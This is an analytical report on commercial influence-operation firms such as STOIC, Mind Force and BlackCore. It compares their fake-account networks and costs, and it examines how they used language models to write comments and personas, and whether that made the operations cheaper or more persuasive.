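OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that STOIC ran campaigns on several subjects. One praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. Another commented on the Indian elections, and OpenAI interrupted it within a day. The operators also seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana. OpenAI banned the accounts they had used to generate text, while Meta banned the firm and demanded that it stop.

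CyberScoop, citing The New York Times, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign and set aside at least $2 million for it. The ministry called the report "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*. Meta counted only about 2,500 followers for STOIC's pages and Instagram accounts. If the ministry did spend $2 million, it paid roughly $800 per follower. Some of the money presumably went to X and the websites, but the campaign would still have been very poor value.

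### Sellers outside Israel

Israel has an unusually visible influence industry, but firms elsewhere sell similar services. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a London communications firm had paid an editor to launder Wikipedia pages for prominent clients. The Citizen Lab's list of recent news describes the clients as governments and billionaires.

Alberto Fittarelli, one of the Citizen Lab's BlackCore researchers, told the Bureau that Wikipedia attracts influence operators because it lets them shape the perceptions of large populations. Editing Wikipedia requires few accounts and no bought followers. Readers go there for information and may be less suspicious of a Wikipedia page than of a stranger's comment on Facebook.

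In Russia and China, commercial firms often work for the state. Meta (2022) linked a Russian network to an information technology firm called Structura and a marketing firm called Social Design Agency. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir write that the Kremlin contracted Social Design Agency to carry out influence operations. In February 2024, the Citizen Lab reported that operators in China ran at least 123 websites disguised as local news outlets in 30 countries. It attributed the sites to Haimai, a public relations firm, because of technical links with the firm's website. Much the same kind of evidence led Viginum to BlackCore.

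Russian firms also compete for influence in Africa. ADF's *Russia Targets Africa With Retooled Information Operations* (2025) describes a mix of government and private work since Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, died in 2023. It quotes the research organisation All Eyes on Wagner, which thinks the private sector now has a central role.

African politicians can also hire people who live in the country. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026) call influence-for-hire "a defining feature of African electoral politics" and describe coordinated networks of paid influencers who work largely out of economic necessity. Unlike BlackCore's invented Angolan personas, real people have friends and know the local jokes, but they can also demand more money or talk to a journalist.

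### PRISONBREAK and the difference a single sponsor makes

In October 2025, the Citizen Lab described PRISONBREAK, a campaign to overthrow the Iranian regime. It also used AI and probably came from Israel, but the researchers thought its operator was most likely an Israeli government body or a private subcontractor working closely with one.

When an operation has one sponsor, its targets reflect that sponsor's interests and are useful evidence of who is behind it. Few governments have as strong an interest in the fall of the Iranian regime as Israel's. A firm with many clients attacks whoever those clients want attacked, so its targets may make no political sense as a group. This is one reason BlackCore's pro-Palestinian targets in France are weaker evidence of Israeli state involvement than an anti-Iranian campaign would be.

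A government can be fooled by its own numbers, but unlike a commercial operator it doesn't need them to win the next contract.

The distinction is not always clear. If the report about the Diaspora Affairs Ministry is right, STOIC was a commercial firm that worked for a government while also writing about Indian politics. BlackCore could likewise have had a state client for one job and private clients for others.

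### From pages and advertisements to comments

Facebook and Meta published comparable figures for three of the earlier firms. The last row below covers the network Meta described in August 2026, which the Citizen Lab thinks was probably BlackCore's.

| Network | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Followers of pages | Followers on Instagram | Spent on advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
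| Archimedes Group, 2019 | 65 | 161 | 4 | 2.8 million | 920 | $812,000 |
| Mind Force, 2022 | 259 | 42 | 107 | 224,000 | 208,000 | $12,000 |
| STOIC, 2024 | 510 | 11 | 32 | 500 | 2,000 | None listed |
| Probably BlackCore, 2026 | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |

Archimedes built pages and paid Facebook to show them to people. The later operators ran fewer and fewer pages, spent very little on advertising, and used most of their accounts to comment, share and like. One possible reason is that advertisements leave a payment trail. Facebook could list the currencies Archimedes had used, including Brazilian reals and Israeli shekels.

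The follower counts are a poor measure of the firms' skill. Archimedes had years to collect its followers, whereas Meta says it stopped Mind Force and STOIC before they could build an audience. At least some of the followers were fake. The table also omits X and TikTok, where much of the later activity took place.

BlackCore does not look like the largest or most successful firm of its kind. Its Facebook page presence was much smaller than that of Archimedes, and even on Instagram its following was only slightly larger than Mind Force's.

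### Training a government's own staff

None of these accounts of Archimedes, Mind Force, Team Jorge or STOIC describes a course like the one in Angola. Team Jorge came closest. According to OCCRP, Hanan claimed to have sold AIMS to the intelligence services of more than ten countries. If he did, somebody presumably showed them how to use it, but learning to use a program is much narrower than a 14-week course with a live campaign.

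Governments had used their own employees for this work before. Nimmo and colleagues linked a network of 596 Facebook accounts and 180 pages in Malaysia to the Royal Malaysia Police. Some of the pages posed as independent news outlets. The operators promoted the police and accused the government's critics of corruption. On weekdays, they paused their activity for lunch. Meta mentioned no contractor in its description of the network, so the operators may have worked out the methods themselves.

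It seems new for a private firm to sell officials training in influence operations and to use a real operation as coursework. The contrast is clearest in Angola, where Mind Force had apparently managed a campaign for the government by 2022 and BlackCore very probably taught government employees to run one in 2026.

This kind of training may be new only to investigators, however. Meta found Mind Force and STOIC by studying accounts, whereas the Citizen Lab learned about the Angolan course from BlackCore's internal report. An earlier firm could have taught the same lessons without leaving anything for Meta to find.

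### Language models writing comments

STOIC used a language model to write comments in bulk in 2024, so the practice was not new in 2026. Its operators generated both posts and the replies to them. They also had a model invent names and biographies based on age, gender and location, as BlackCore's persona software seems to have done. In December 2022, Team Jorge had shown the undercover reporters a tool that generated fake news from keywords in a chosen tone.

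BlackCore's comments were probably better than STOIC's, which often had nothing to do with the post. For example, a STOIC comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The comments from the 2026 network were relevant to the posts they appeared under.

In 2022, Meta examined Cyber Front Z, a group in St Petersburg that paid people to post in support of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its workers mostly wrote unique comments and often replied to the substance of a post. BlackCore therefore seems to have automated work that paid workers used to do, without inventing a new way to deceive people.

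### Moving accounts between countries

Reusing accounts wasn't new either. OpenAI saw STOIC accounts that had posted about Canada switch to posting about the United States, India or the Histadrut. One account posted about Canada and India within four days.

The earlier Israeli networks had kept their work in different countries more separate, at least on the surface. Archimedes had different pages for different countries, and Mind Force had a cluster for each. But Facebook's automatic recommendations under an Archimedes page supposedly from Mozambique included pages about Mexico and Honduras. The pages' subjects had nothing in common, so DFRLab thought the recommendations were probably based on a relationship between the accounts behind them.

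BlackCore's operators apparently went a bit further than STOIC by changing the personas' names and nationalities as well as their subjects. For example, "Alex Dupuis" became "Carlos Fernandes". But other operators had renamed fake accounts before. Franklin and colleagues report that after a Croatian group exposed part of a domestic network supporting the ruling party, the network's operators changed the names and pictures of its fake accounts.

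Reusing accounts saves money because an operator doesn't have to buy and age a new set for every client. But it puts clients at risk, since anyone who exposes one campaign can find the others. A government in Luanda that wanted discretion, for example, would probably not have chosen to share accounts with a smear campaign in Marseille.

### Whether AI makes operations cheaper

Wages at Cyber Front Z show roughly what human-written comments cost just before language models became widely available. The Russian outlet Fontanka sent undercover reporters to its office in 2022 and found that workers earned 45,000 roubles a month, then about $440, and were supposed to post 200 comments a day. Over 22 working days, a worker would post 4,400 comments at about ten cents each, not counting rent or managers' pay.

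Comments could also be much cheaper than Cyber Front Z's. NATO StratCom COE paid less than 1.5 euro cents each in its market test, but Cyber Front Z's workers read the posts first. A language model can read a post and write a suitable reply for a fraction of a cent, so tailored comments can cost no more than ordinary spam.

That makes the writing much cheaper, but operators also need accounts to post from. OCCRP found that services for passing a phone verification check charged 50 cents or less per account. If an operator pays 50 cents and the platform disables the account after ten comments, verification alone adds five cents to each comment, far more than the text cost. STOIC's operators had this problem because Meta kept disabling their accounts.

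Ordinary automation had also reduced the need for staff before language models did. Hanan's brother Zohar told the undercover reporters that one operator could control about 300 profiles. Meta estimated that several dozen people ran Cyber Front Z's 1,037 Instagram accounts, which works out at perhaps 20 to 40 each. Zohar's figure comes from a sales pitch and Meta's is an estimate, so the real gap may be smaller.

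OpenAI's early cases suggest that influence operations used AI to supplement human work. KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel* notes that none of the operations OpenAI disrupted in 2024 used only AI-generated content. BlackCore still needed people for much of its work in 2026.

### Whether it makes them more persuasive

The evidence from real campaigns is much less favourable to the sellers. Franklin and colleagues report that real users often replied to STOIC's comments by calling them propaganda. OpenAI found that the campaign drew little engagement except from its own accounts. One of the campaign's YouTube channels had a single video with no views. OpenAI placed the campaign in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. This category is for campaigns that post on several platforms but show no sign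 that outsiders are significantly amplifying them.

These observations don't show whether AI-written text persuades people better than human writing. Meta and OpenAI did not test readers' opinions, and a reader can change their mind without clicking on anything. Platforms had also removed many of STOIC's accounts by the time OpenAI looked. The campaigns the two companies caught may have been less effective than the ones they missed.

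In 2024 Meta said it had seen no new AI tactics that would impede its ability to disrupt these networks. This was a judgement about detection and doesn't directly measure persuasion, since an operation that is easy to detect can still persuade people before it is removed.

BlackCore's commenting method depends more on making it seem that many people agree than on the quality of the argument. Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation, tried this on 28 March 2022 under a post by Finland's defence minister. Of the 255 accounts that commented, just over 20 belonged to the operation and almost 200 came from Ukraine. With a language model, those 20 or so accounts could have written thousands of comments, but readers would still have seen the same few names. To outnumber the Ukrainians, the operators would have needed about 180 more accounts that lasted long enough to be seen.
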